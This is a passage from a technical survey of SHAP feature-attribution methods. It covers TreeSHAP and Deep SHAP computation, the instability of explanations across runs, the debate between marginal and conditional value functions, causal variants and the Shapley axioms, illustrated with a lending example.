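For decision trees, software can avoid sampling coalitions. The original TreeSHAP, which Lundberg and colleagues published in 2018, does not need reference rows either. It follows the branch that fits the explained input when a split uses a present feature. Otherwise it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training cases that went that way. Handling each coalition separately would take time proportional to T·L·2^d for T trees with up to L leaves. TreeSHAP processes all coalitions in one pass by recording what proportion of the coalitions of each size reach each branch, which reduces the time to T·L·D², where D is the depth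 of the trees. Lundberg and colleagues explained a prediction from 1,000 trees of depth 10, with 100 features, in 0.08 seconds. *Linear TreeShap* (2022) reduced D² to D.

This version, called path-dependent, computes exact Shapley values only for its own value function. Lundberg and colleagues meant that function to be the conditional expectation, but *Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees* (2022) points out that the branch weights assume the splitting feature is independent of the others. The error can be serious, as *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024) shows by constructing two trees that make the same predictions but whose path-dependent values for a feature have opposite signs.

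The same thing can happen in the lending example. Suppose the lender has 100 past applicants: 45 with (5, 1), 45 with (2, 4), 5 with (5, 4) and 5 with (2, 1). Two trees give the cautious lender's offer for each combination, but one splits on income first and the other on collateral first. For the applicant with (5, 1), path-dependent TreeSHAP returns −0.15 for income and −0.45 for collateral from the income-first tree, but +0.45 for income and −1.05 for collateral from the collateral-first tree. With these data, the income-first tree happens to yield the exact conditional SHAP values and the collateral-first tree the exact marginal ones. A user of a large ensemble has no easy way to tell whether the output is closer to the conditional or the marginal values.

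The interventional version of TreeSHAP computes marginal SHAP exactly for a given set of reference rows. For each row, it finds the leaves that some mixture of the row's values and the explained input's values can reach. For each of these leaves, it counts how many features must take the explained input's value and how many must take the row's, and a short formula turns the two counts into each feature's share of the leaf's output. Laberge and Pequignot (2022) formally proved that the procedure works in *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP*. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) emphasises that the results depend only on the model's predictions, so both lending trees get +0.45 and −1.05. That paper also says the interventional version is the software's default. Its running time grows with the number of reference rows.

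### Deep SHAP

Neural networks have no comparable exact shortcut. Deep SHAP adapts DeepLIFT, an earlier method that passes contributions back from a network's output to its inputs. Deep SHAP calculates exact SHAP values for each simple component, such as a single non-linear step, and divides them by the change in that component's input to get a multiplier. It then multiplies these multipliers along each path through the network and adds up the results. The final values are approximate because this combination treats each multiplier as a fixed slope, whichever features are in the coalition.

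A small network can compute the cautious lender's rule as x2 − max(0, x2 − x1). Between the typical applicant and this one, x2 − x1 falls from 2 to −4, so the non-linear step, max(0, x2 − x1), falls from 2 to 0. The multiplier is the ratio of these two changes, 2/6, or one third. Income therefore gets +1. Collateral gets −3 directly and +1 through the non-linear step, for a total of −2. These match the exact SHAP values only because the two features change x2 − x1 by equal amounts. If typical collateral were 8, the exact values would be (1.5, −2.5), but Deep SHAP would return (1.8, −2.8). Both pairs sum to −1, so checking the total would not reveal the error.

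### Which cases have fast exact algorithms?

Researchers have worked out which combinations of model and value function allow an exact algorithm whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Most earlier work concentrated on conditional SHAP, and *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) extended these results well beyond it. In the table, "hard" means that no polynomial-time algorithm exists unless some widely believed conjectures in computer science are false.

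| Model | One reference input | Marginal SHAP over data rows | Conditional SHAP over data rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, single trees, sums of trees | Polynomial | Polynomial | Hard |
| Trees that vote on a class | Hard | Hard | Hard |
| Neural networks with sigmoid units | Hard | Hard | Hard even for independent features |

Marzouk and colleagues also showed that the polynomial-time results still hold when a hidden Markov model replaces the data rows. In such a model, an unobserved state influences each successive feature. TreeSHAP could therefore use a much richer description of the population than a finite list of past cases.

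SHAP values are harder to compute when trees vote than when their outputs are summed, even if the trees are the same. The proof encodes a logical formula in the votes. For a formula with m clauses, it uses one tree per clause, which votes yes only if its clause is true and an extra feature is switched on. It also includes m − 1 trees that always vote no, so a majority requires every clause to be true. If the reference is all zeros and the explained input is all ones, the coalitions cover every possible assignment of true and false. The extra feature then has a positive SHAP value exactly when some assignment satisfies the formula, and deciding whether one does is a well-known hard problem. Users of a gradient-boosted classifier can avoid this difficulty by explaining its raw score, which is a sum, instead of its final class.

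These results concern the worst case and large numbers of features. With ten features there are only 1,024 coalitions, so a computer can run almost any model on all of them.

### Different explanations from the same model

Even when every coalition is included, an explanation can change between runs because software usually draws the reference rows at random. Hwang, Lee and colleagues measured this on four datasets in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026). They ran KernelSHAP with five random seeds and 100 reference rows, a number common in the official SHAP tutorials, while keeping the trained model and the explained input the same. The five runs give ten pairs to compare for each case. The table shows their results for a neural network designed for tabular data.

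| Dataset | Features | Cases explained | Pairs of runs with different top three features | Pairs with a different leading feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 16 | 198 | 28% | 4.4% |
| Diabetes | 8 | 79 | 30% | 5.9% |
| ACS Income | 8 | 9,192 | 24% | – |
| Give Me Some Credit | 10 | 9,000 | 49% | 42.9% |

On Give Me Some Credit, a set of borrowers' records, the leading feature differed among the five runs for 68% of the cases. Explanations could vary even when the model's prediction was confident. The model gave one German Credit applicant a 94% probability of being a bad risk, but no feature appeared in the top three in more than three of the five runs. Credit amount had attributions ranging from 0.018 to 0.088 and ranked anywhere from first to sixth. This applicant is an extreme case, since the median applicant in the same dataset had three features that reached the top three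 in at least four runs.

The usual measure, the Euclidean distance between two sets of attributions, does not detect most of this instability. Hwang and colleagues compared these distances with the distance expected if a fixed total were divided among the features at random. With 100 reference rows, the share of pairs that exceeded this benchmark rounded to 0% for every dataset and model. Tiny changes can still reorder attributions that are close in size.

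Suppose all of the cautious lender's past applicants have collateral of 4, but half have an income of 2 and half have no income. The reference (2, 4) gives SHAP values of (1, −2), and (0, 4) gives (2.5, −1.5). The average over the whole population is (1.75, −1.75), so the two features tie in magnitude. A random sample of 100 might contain 55 applicants with some income, which gives (1.675, −1.775) and ranks collateral first. Another might contain 45, which gives (1.825, −1.725) and ranks income first. The distance between the two explanations is only 0.16, but a lender that reports the top-ranked feature as the main reason would give the applicant a different reason depending on the sample.

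The reference rows are the likely source of the measured variation for the three datasets with ten features or fewer, because the budget covered every coalition. German Credit has 65,536 coalitions, and KernelSHAP sampled only 1,024 of them, with a seed that Hwang and colleagues could not control, so its figures include variation from both the reference rows and the coalition sampling. They also used general-purpose estimators for tree models. Interventional TreeSHAP would remove the variation due to coalitions but not the variation due to reference rows.

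### Reducing the variation, and what it costs

A common remedy is to summarise the data with K-means, an algorithm that groups similar rows and represents each group by its centre. Hwang and colleagues found that K-means made repeated runs much more consistent, but the results often differed in the same way from the answer based on all the training data. For a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, the top three features differed from those of the full-data explanation in 89% of comparisons with K-means and in 6% with randomly chosen rows. This is partly because the average of a non-linear model's outputs differs from its output for an average input. In the population just described, a single averaged applicant with (1, 4) would give (1.5, −1.5) in every run instead of the correct (1.75, −1.75). The software also rounds each coordinate of a centre to a value found in the data, which can produce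 combinations that no real applicant has.

CTE, which selects a small set of real rows to match the whole distribution, gives results that are closer to the full-data answer than random sampling does, but not much steadier. On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, it lowered the share of pairs with different leading features from 42.9% to 32.0%.

More reference rows help more reliably, at least when the increase is large. With the same neural network and dataset, going from 100 to 1,600 rows reduced the share of pairs with different top three features from 49% to 19%. On Diabetes, using all 313 training rows nearly eliminated the disagreement. On German Credit, the top three still changed in roughly 9–13% of pairs for the two neural networks even with all training rows, because KernelSHAP was still sampling coalitions.

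Computing time depends mainly on how many predictions need explaining. Explaining the 9,000 Give Me Some Credit cases once, with 100 rows and 1,024 coalitions, took about 24 hours on one data-centre graphics processor. Five runs would take five days, and a single run with 1,600 rows would take about 16 days if the time grew in proportion to the number of rows. With 100 rows, explaining one applicant's prediction would take about ten seconds per run, so a lender answering a complaint could easily do five or more runs.

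Repeated runs also let the user report how much the attributions vary. Hwang and colleagues suggest giving each feature's median attribution, its range of values and ranks, and how often it reaches the top three. Averaging the runs also improves the estimate. Marginal SHAP values are averages over reference rows, so the mean of five runs with 100 rows each is about as accurate as one run with 500. *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation* (2026) presents a version of KernelSHAP that estimates the variance due to sampling coalitions from a single run, which takes less computation than repeated runs. That estimate leaves out the variation due to the choice of reference rows.

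Retraining the model adds another source of variation, which Hwang and colleagues generally found to be the larger one on the two small datasets. In *RoSHAP*, Xiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) repeatedly refit the model on resampled data and rank features by how large and stable their SHAP values are. In a simulation with 1,000 features, of which 10 carried real signal, SHAP values from a single fit put 4 of the 10 in the top 12, while rankings based on 10 or 1,000 refits put 8 there. Refitting helps a researcher who wants to know which features matter in the data. But an applicant asking about a past loan decision needs the spread of SHAP values for the model that made it, because a retrained model might have offered a different loan.

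## What should stand in for the features that are left out?

Most models cannot run with a value missing, so SHAP has to fill in the absent features, and how it fills them in can change the explanation. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, calls the value function, and hence the filling rule, "often the most consequential modelling choice" in a Shapley explanation.

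### Two filling rules

Let x be the explained input, S a coalition and X a random case from the population. Write x_S for the explained input's values of the features in S, and X_R for the random case's values of all the others. The two main rules are

marginal SHAP: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) ]

conditional SHAP: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) | X_S = x_S ]

The marginal rule takes the absent values from the whole population, and the conditional rule takes them only from cases that match the explained input on the features in S. If the features are independent, the two rules give the same result.

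They differ even on a very small model. Suppose f = x2, so the model ignores x1, and the data contain only the pairs (0,0) and (1,1), equally often. For the explained input (1,1), the prediction is 1 and the average prediction is 0.5, which leaves 0.5 to divide between the two features.

| Features present | v under the marginal rule | v under the conditional rule |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
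| x1 only | 0.5 | 1 |
| x2 only | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| **SHAP values (x1, x2)** | **(0, 0.5)** | **(0.25, 0.25)** |

The rules differ only when x1 is present alone. Setting x1 to 1 does not change the model's output, so the marginal value stays at 0.5. But in these data x2 is always 1 when x1 is 1, so the conditional value rises to 1. The conditional rule therefore gives half the credit to x1, which the model does not use.

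The choice of rule can also reverse the sign of a feature's attribution. With the cautious lender's 100 past applicants as the reference, income gets +0.45 from marginal SHAP and −0.15 from conditional SHAP. The average offer to those applicants is 1.6. Marginal SHAP combines an income of 5 with everyone's collateral, which is 1 for half the applicants and 4 for the other half, so the average offer rises to 2.5. Conditional SHAP uses only the 50 applicants who have an income of 5. Their average offer is 1.3, because 45 of them have collateral of only 1.

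The −0.15 describes a pattern among the applicants. High incomes in this population usually come with poor collateral, so learning that someone has a high income lowers the best guess of their offer. The number cannot describe the effect of income within the lender's rule, because under that rule more income never reduces an offer.

On real data, the disagreement ranges from modest to large. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) compared marginal sampling with an approximate form of conditional sampling, using its own attribution method instead of SHAP. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.80–0.82 for insurance data but only 0.47–0.58 for Californian house prices. The largest changes affected strongly correlated features, such as latitude and longitude.

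### The case for the marginal rule

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional rule and offered the marginal one as an approximation. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argued that the supposed approximation was the right target all along. Their argument separates the quantities in the world from the numbers that someone feeds into a program. An applicant's income and collateral may have a common cause, but a bank can type any income into its model without altering the collateral field. To learn what an input does to the output, one sets that input and leaves the others as they usually are. Causal inference calls this an intervention and writes it do(X_S = x_S). For the inputs of a program,

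E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S) ] = E[ f(x_S, X_R) ]

which is the marginal rule. The conditional expectation mixes the effect of an input with whatever its value reveals about the other inputs. Nobody needs to know how the real-world quantities affect each other to use this argument, because it relies only on the fact that a program's inputs cause its output.

Marginal SHAP therefore always gives zero to a feature the model does not use. Conditional SHAP can give credit to such a feature, as Sundararajan and Najmi (2020) showed in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*. They trained a linear model of diabetes progression on records of 442 patients with ten features. The training method, lasso, left non-zero coefficients on only three: body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement. Conditional SHAP also gave credit to the other seven, including sex, so an auditor checking that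 the model ignored sex could have reached the wrong conclusion.

Shapley's axioms do not prevent an unused feature from receiving credit. They guarantee zero credit only to a feature that never changes the value function, and under the conditional rule a feature the model doesn't use can change it.

Some of the problems in the diabetes study came from estimation. Sundararajan and Najmi averaged the model's output over training cases that matched the explained patient, and exact matches are rare for continuous measurements. If all of a patient's values are unique, matching on any one of them leaves only that patient, and every feature gets the same attribution whatever the model does. If the cautious lender recorded amounts to the penny, the applicant's income and collateral could get −0.3 each for this reason alone. Accepting near matches helps, but Sundararajan and Najmi got different attributions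 with two reasonable definitions of "near". Better estimates would reduce this problem, but features the model doesn't use would still get credit if they are correlated with features it does use.

Conditional SHAP also depends on which columns the analyst includes. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, considered a dataset with features A and B and then added C, an exact copy of B. With two features, A comes first in half of the orders in which features can be added. Once C is included, A comes first in only a third of the orders and follows B or C in the rest. This changes A's attribution even though the model's predictions stay the same.

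Suppose the cautious lender's file repeats the collateral in euros and the rule ignores that column. Income's conditional SHAP value moves from −0.15 to −0.10. The two collateral columns get −0.25 each, or −0.50 in total, compared with −0.45 for the single column. Marginal SHAP still gives +0.45 to income, −1.05 to the original collateral column and 0 to the copy. Kumar and colleagues pointed out that this affects fairness audits. If a harmless-looking feature duplicates a sensitive one, two auditors of the same function can report different conditional SHAP values because only one of them included both features.

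### The case for realistic inputs

The marginal rule has its own problem with duplicates. If a model uses both collateral columns, marginal SHAP will run it on applicants whose collateral is low in pounds and high in euros. Kumar and colleagues gave the example of a model with three features, the third being the product of the other two. Replacing the third with its value from another case will almost always break that equation. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, pointed out that with census data the rule can create people whose marital status is "never married" and whose household role is "husband". Nothing in training makes a model's outputs sensible for such inputs, but marginal SHAP still includes them in the average.

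Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, defended the conditional rule on the grounds that v(S) should resemble the model's output for this case when only the features in S are known. The conditional expectation is the natural choice for that purpose because it is the guess with the smallest expected squared error. They extended KernelSHAP to estimate it by modelling how the features vary together, and they proposed reporting a single combined attribution for each group of dependent features. Grouping would remove the arbitrary split between pounds and euros, but it would not show which column the model used.

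Marginal SHAP can also give different explanations for models that nobody could tell apart in use. If the data contain only (0,0) and (1,1), the models x1, x2 and (x1 + x2)/2 always agree. Marginal SHAP explains their predictions for (1,1) as (0.5, 0), (0, 0.5) and (0.25, 0.25) respectively, while conditional SHAP gives (0.25, 0.25) for all three. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) proved in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* that, in general, conditional SHAP gives the same explanation to any two models that agree on the data distribution. Because marginal SHAP relies on unrealistic inputs, a model's owner can also manipulate its explanations.

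Frye and colleagues also tested both rules on artificial outliers. Each of 10,000 cases had 20 features. In 99% of cases, all the features were noisy readings of one hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the remaining 1%, the outliers, the first five features were readings of the opposite value. A tree-based outlier detector classified every case correctly. The researchers counted an explanation of an outlier as wrong unless those five features had the five highest attributions. Marginal SHAP was wrong for about a quarter of the outliers at the lowest noise level and two-thirds at the highest, and conditional SHAP was wrong far less often.

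This happened because combining features from two cases often produces values that don't fit together, so marginal SHAP was comparing a real outlier with artificial ones. One objection to the scoring is that the "right" answer describes how the researchers made the outliers, which may not be how the detector found them.

Another of their experiments helps show what conditional SHAP measures. They trained a random forest to predict LSD use from the use of ten other drugs, then trained a separate forest for each of the 1,024 coalitions. They calculated Shapley values for the gains in accuracy from retraining, and these agreed with the full forest's conditional SHAP values averaged over the data. For a model close to the best possible, conditional SHAP thus indicates how well each feature predicts the outcome, without retraining.

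### True to the model or true to the data

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) concluded that the choice of rule depends on the purpose of the explanation. Someone who wants to know how a particular model works should use the marginal rule, which is true to the model. The conditional rule, which is true to the data, may be preferable for someone using the model to learn about a natural process. They ran one experiment for each purpose.

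For the lending experiment, they trained a logistic regression to predict default on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. They ranked each applicant's features by each kind of SHAP value, then replaced up to ten of them, in that order, with their population averages. Predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This was almost inevitable because the model's log-odds are a linear function of the features, so moving a feature to its average changes them by that feature's marginal SHAP value. The experiment illustrates what marginal SHAP measures but is weak independent evidence in its favour.

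The biological experiment used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 of those genes plus noise. A lasso model tends to use one gene from a correlated group and leave out the others. Conditional SHAP spread the credit across each group, and its ranking recovered more of the 40 true genes than the marginal ranking.

Changing the model to elastic net, a variant of lasso that shares weight among correlated features, worked about as well as the conditional calculation. With elastic net, the marginal ranking also recovered more of the true genes. Fitting it took seconds, while the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop. A scientist who wants explanations that are true to the data may therefore do better to change the model than the filling rule.

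Crediting features that a model doesn't use could help an auditor detect when the model reconstructs a sensitive feature from its correlates. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model of mortality on American health survey data without body mass index, and conditional SHAP still gave that feature credit because it was correlated with waist size and other inputs. They acknowledged that an ordinary correlation analysis could also alert an auditor to this kind of reconstruction.

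Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023) proposed a compromise in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*. Their method sets the present features as the marginal rule does, then discards unrealistic combinations before averaging. They found its results less sensitive to correlations than those of other methods that use only realistic inputs. In the two-feature case, though, it discards (1,0), leaving only (1,1), and returns (0.25, 0.25), as conditional SHAP does.

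In that case, no rule can both use only realistic inputs and assign zero to features the model doesn't use. The models x1 and x2 agree on every realistic input, so a rule that uses only those inputs must explain them identically. But a rule that assigns zero to unused features must return (0.5, 0) for the first model and (0, 0.5) for the second. Correlated features bring real datasets close to this situation.

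Packages such as shapr compute conditional SHAP, but *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) notes that they give no confidence intervals with proven coverage for the overall importances they return.

### What causal knowledge adds

Neither rule takes account of which features cause which. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) illustrated this in *Causal Shapley Values* with a model that predicts bicycle rentals from temperature and ignores the season. Marginal SHAP gives the same explanation for an autumn day and a winter day that are both at 13°C, although 13°C is cool for that autumn and warm for that winter. Conditional SHAP gives the season credit, but it would do so even if the season did not affect the temperature and the two only shared a cause.

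Their alternative, causal SHAP, uses v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S) ], the expression that Janzing and colleagues used, but places the intervention in the world instead of in the program. Changing the season then changes the likely temperature, while changing the temperature leaves the season alone. Asymmetric Shapley values, proposed by Frye and colleagues, keep the conditional rule and average only over orders in which known causes come before their effects. For f = x2 and the input (1,1), the attributions depend on the causal story behind the same data:

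| Relation between the features | Marginal | Conditional | Causal | Asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 causes x2 | (0, 0.5) | (0.25, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.25) | (0.5, 0) |
| x2 causes x1 | (0, 0.5) | (0.25, 0.25) | (0, 0.5) | (0, 0.5) |
| A hidden factor causes both | (0, 0.5) | (0.25, 0.25) | (0, 0.5) | (0.25, 0.25) |

If x1 causes x2, asymmetric Shapley values assign all the credit to x1, the root cause, even though the model does not use x1. If a hidden factor causes both, they still assign credit to x1. Heskes and colleagues consider this a mistake because changing x1 would not change x2.

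The analyst cannot tell from the data alone which row applies. Users of *shapr* (2025) must supply a partial causal order, in which they may group features whose order they do not know. For causal SHAP, they must also state which groups have hidden common causes. Even a crude order can change the attributions a great deal. In a model of who earns more than $50,000, Frye and colleagues placed age, sex, race and native country before eight other features. The overall attribution for sex went from fairly small to the largest of all, because sex helps to predict marital status, occupation and working hours.

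Placing features in an order can change their asymmetric Shapley values even when the features have no causal effect on each other. Suppose a model returns 1 when exactly one of two independent coins shows heads. When the prediction is 1, each coin gets 0.25 by symmetry. Heskes and colleagues point out that declaring the first coin earlier changes the asymmetric values to 0 for the first coin and 0.5 for the second.

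Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, object that under such orders an early cause gets no credit for acting jointly with a later feature. They assign an attribution to each arrow in the causal diagram instead of to each feature. This separates direct from indirect influence but requires the complete diagram.

### Choosing the right yardstick

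Many researchers who test explanations on correlated features report that the explanations are wrong, but this result depends on what they count as right. One example is *Explainability in machine learning* (June 2026), which Cickovic and Serafino, two Bank of England staff members, wrote in a personal capacity. They generated datasets of 50,000 rows and 50 features, some with independent features and some with correlated ones. Most of the correlations were weak, with a median size of about 0.20. The outcome was always a weighted sum of the features plus noise. They trained a linear regression, a random forest, a gradient-boosted model and a neural network, and ranked the features with SHAP, LIME and two methods that describe whole models.

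They then compared these rankings with the order of the true weights over 500 runs. Rank agreement was close to 1 for independent features. For correlated features the median typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and some runs had negative agreement. Cickovic and Serafino concluded that even mild correlation can hide what drives a model's behaviour.

Their results do not establish that conclusion, because the true weights describe the process that generated the data, not the fitted models. Suppose the outcome depends on income, but a forest has learned to rely on a spending figure that closely tracks income. An explanation that ranks spending first would describe the forest correctly but still score lower against the true weights. Low agreement could mean that the model differs from the process, that the explanation misdescribes the model, or both. The researchers could have checked this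 for the linear regression by scoring its explanations against the fitted coefficients, which can be read directly.

The simulation does support a narrower warning, that reading one model's attributions as a ranking of what drives the outcome in the world will often mislead, even when correlations are modest. This matters more for scientific uses of SHAP than for checking a lender's model.

A different benchmark can just as easily favour the marginal rule. Janzing and colleagues tested both rules on linear models, taking the correct attribution to be each feature's coefficient times the feature's difference from its average. Marginal SHAP matched this almost exactly, while conditional SHAP did not. But that product is the marginal SHAP value of a linear model, so marginal SHAP was almost certain to do better.

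Suppressor variables raise the same issue, since they may have no association with the outcome on their own yet help a model by accounting for noise in another feature. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, use the example of patients who eat breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. In their example, blood glucose equals 85, plus 0.4 times the carbohydrate eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus random noise. Carbohydrate intake averages 60 and is unrelated to diabetes, which affects 15% of patients.

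For a patient with a glucose reading of 145, a model that calculates the probabilities correctly puts the chance of diabetes at 81% if breakfast is unknown and 99% if the patient ate 60 units of carbohydrate. If the patient ate 100 units, breakfast accounts for so much of the reading that the chance falls back to 15%. In this last case, conditional SHAP gives glucose +0.33 and carbohydrate −0.33. A reader might wrongly infer from the negative value that a heavy breakfast protects against diabetes.

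Martin and Haufe propose treating the other features as if someone had set them, instead of observing them. If someone had fixed the glucose level, knowing what the patient ate for breakfast would not help predict diabetes, so carbohydrate gets zero. The method needs a causal diagram, and it does not satisfy efficiency, because glucose keeps its +0.33 although this patient's prediction equals the average. Judging each feature only by its own association with the outcome would also give carbohydrate zero, but it would miss features that matter only in combination, like the two coins.

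Zero is the right attribution for a researcher asking which measurements are associated with diabetes, but it would mislead an engineer checking the model, because changing the carbohydrate entry from 60 to 100 moves the output from 99% to 15%. The negative attribution correctly reflects the output's dependence on that entry, and is wrong only if read as a description of how breakfast is related to diabetes.

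### When equally good models disagree

Correlation also affects which model training produces. If two features carry nearly the same information, a model can rely on either without losing accuracy, and a different random seed may tip the balance. This variation is separate from the sampling noise in repeated explanations of one fixed model. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that it limits any ranking of features by overall importance. They defined three properties:

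- A ranking is faithful to a model if it places one feature above another whenever that model's attributions do.
- It is stable if it stays the same for every retrained model.
- It is complete if it decides the order of every pair, with no ties. (This has nothing to do with the "completeness" that some papers use as a name for efficiency.)

No ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when the features are collinear, meaning strongly correlated, and retrained models order them differently. Suppose one model relies more on income and another relies more on the ratio of debt to income. A complete ranking must put one of them first, say income. A stable ranking must then put income first for both models, which is unfaithful to the second. The argument applies to any attribution method, and the researchers checked the proof by computer in the proof language Lean.

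The proof assumes that such a pair of models exists, so its practical importance depends on how often training produces one. If two features are interchangeable and the algorithm has no built-in preference, each ranks higher in half of the trained models, and two retrained models disagree on the order in half of all comparisons. If one feature is clearly more useful, retraining may never reverse the order. Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets and found unstable rankings in 68% of them.

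The type of model affects how unevenly attribution is split between correlated features. Lasso may give all the weight to one feature of a correlated pair. Random forests train their trees independently, so the imbalance shrinks as the number of trees grows. For gradient boosting, an idealised formula predicts that at a correlation of 0.9 the favoured feature will appear in 5.3 times as many splits as the other. In experiments the ratio was only about 2 for trees with a single split and 1.3 for trees of depth three.

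When the features have equal causal effects, conditional SHAP brings their attributions closer together but does not remove the conflict, because small differences between retrained models can still reverse a near tie. Caraker and colleagues recommend training at least 25 models and averaging their overall SHAP importances, which they report cuts reversals to below 1%. Interchangeable features then come out roughly equal, so the method gives more stable results but not a complete ranking.

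The average across retrained models describes what models of this kind tend to learn from the data. A lender could use it to report that income and the debt ratio matter about equally on average, but not to explain a refusal that came from one of the models.

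## Why do different methods explain the same prediction differently?

Two attribution methods may divide the same offer differently among the features, even when a lender uses the same trained model, applicant and reference for both. This can happen without an error in either method, because they follow different rules for dividing a total, and those rules give different results when features interact.

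### What the uniqueness theorem proves

Supporters of SHAP often appeal to a theorem that Shapley published in 1953. It starts from a finished value function v, which assigns a number to every coalition, and asks how to divide the total among the players. Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues (2022), in *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning*, list the four properties, or axioms, that it requires of the division:

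- **Efficiency:** the attributions sum to the value of the full coalition minus the value of the empty one.
- **Symmetry:** two features that would add the same amount to every coalition get equal attributions.
- **Dummy:** a feature that adds nothing to any coalition gets zero.
- **Additivity:** if v is the sum of two value functions, each feature's attribution is the sum of its attributions under the two.

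Only the Shapley value has all four properties. The cautious lender's offer illustrates why. The reference applicant, (2, 4), gets 2. Switching to this applicant's income alone adds 2, and switching to their collateral alone subtracts 1. Those two effects would bring the offer to 3, but the actual offer is 1, so the remaining −2 comes from changing both features together. Efficiency and symmetry require the two features to split this joint effect equally, and the dummy axiom would give no share to any uninvolved feature. By additivity, each feature's shares can be summed, which gives income 2 − 1 = 1 and collateral −1 − 1 = −2. The same steps work for any number of features.

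The theorem proves that each value function v has exactly one fair division, if fairness means these four axioms, but it does not establish which v to use. Sundararajan and Najmi list several value functions used to explain predictions, and argue that this variety makes the uniqueness result meaningless as a defence of any one of them.

The axioms also apply to the value function v, not directly to the model. Suppose a model adds two scores, and an applicant has a 2 on both. If 90% of the population has a 2 on the first score and 10% has a 2 on the second, with everyone else scoring 1 in each case, the SHAP values are 0.1 and 0.9. Although the model weights the scores equally, symmetry does not require equal SHAP values, because v also depends on how the scores are distributed in the population.

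Additivity is the most disputed axiom. Kumar and colleagues quote a game theory textbook's description of it as "not nearly so innocent as the other two", and they describe a rule that satisfies the rest. The rule gives zero to every dummy feature and divides the total equally among the others, so the cautious lender's income and collateral would get −0.5 each. This rule is useless for a linear model, because a feature with a tiny effect would get as much as one with a huge effect. Kumar and colleagues accept that additivity is needed for linear models. It also suits models that are sums, such as gradient-boosted trees, because the explanation of the whole model is then the sum of the explanations of its trees. They argue that additivity has no such justification for models that are not additive.

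### A gap in the SHAP paper's version

Lundberg and Lee based their argument on a different theorem, proved by the economist H. Peyton Young in 1985, which also requires symmetry. They claimed that symmetry was redundant and that local accuracy, missingness and consistency were enough to single out Shapley values. Sundararajan and Najmi showed that this is wrong. One counterexample is the model x1·x2·x3, with every feature equal to 1 in the explained input and almost always 0 in the reference. A method that always adds the features in the order x1, x2, x3 gives essentially all the credit to x3, because the product is almost always zero until x3 is added. This method meets all three conditions, but Shapley values give each feature one third of the credit.

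The theorem holds once symmetry is added back, and few people would object to that assumption. Without it, someone could always add income first for the cautious lender, report (2, −3), and still meet the three published conditions.

Deep SHAP works through a neural network one component at a time, so its output can depend on how the developer arranged the calculation. Sundararajan and Najmi illustrate this with the same product, x1·x2·x3. If the network computes x1·x2 first and then multiplies by x3, the attributions to x1, x2 and x3 are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. If it computes x2·x3 first, they are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Both networks compute the same function, and the Shapley values for the whole function would be one third each.

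### Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and Najmi looked for axioms that apply to the model itself, and found that two methods could each claim to be unique. Baseline Shapley is the Shapley value with a single reference input x′. Its value function is

v(S) = f(x_S, x′_R)

where R is the set of absent features. This is the calculation that gave the cautious lender's applicant (1, −2). Integrated Gradients instead moves all the features from the reference to the explained input together, along a straight line, and adds up the effect of each feature on the way:

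IGi = (xi − x′i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xi (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Here α is the proportion of the distance covered. The method needs a model with usable gradients, which rules out tree ensembles.

Their example is (x1 + x2)³ at (5, 1), with a reference of (0, 0). The output is 216. Integrated Gradients gives 180 to x1 and 36 to x2, while Baseline Shapley gives 170 and 46. Expanding the cube shows where the ten units go:

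| Term | Value | Baseline Shapley (x1, x2) | Integrated Gradients (x1, x2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1³ | 125 | 125, 0 | 125, 0 |
| 3·x1²·x2 | 75 | 37.5, 37.5 | 50, 25 |
| 3·x1·x2² | 15 | 7.5, 7.5 | 5, 10 |
| x2³ | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| **Total** | **216** | **170, 46** | **180, 36** |

Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients give the same attributions for terms that involve one feature. When a term involves several features, Baseline Shapley splits it equally among them, while Integrated Gradients splits it in proportion to their exponents.

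The two are also closely related. Baseline Shapley switches each feature from its reference value to its final value in one jump. If each feature instead moves in two equal steps, and we average over all possible orders of the four steps, x1 gets 175. With more, smaller steps, the result approaches 180 because the typical route comes closer to the straight line.

Both methods satisfy efficiency, symmetry, dummy and linearity, which is a slightly stronger form of additivity. They also satisfy affine scale invariance, which means that changing a feature's units, for example from Celsius to Fahrenheit, does not change its attribution. One further axiom separates them:

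- **Demand monotonicity** applies when raising a feature never lowers the output. Raising that feature's value in the explained input must then never lower its attribution. Baseline Shapley is the only method that combines this with the shared axioms.
- **Proportionality** applies when the output depends only on the sum of the features and the reference is zero. The attributions must then be proportional to the features' values. Integrated Gradients is the only method that combines this with the shared axioms.

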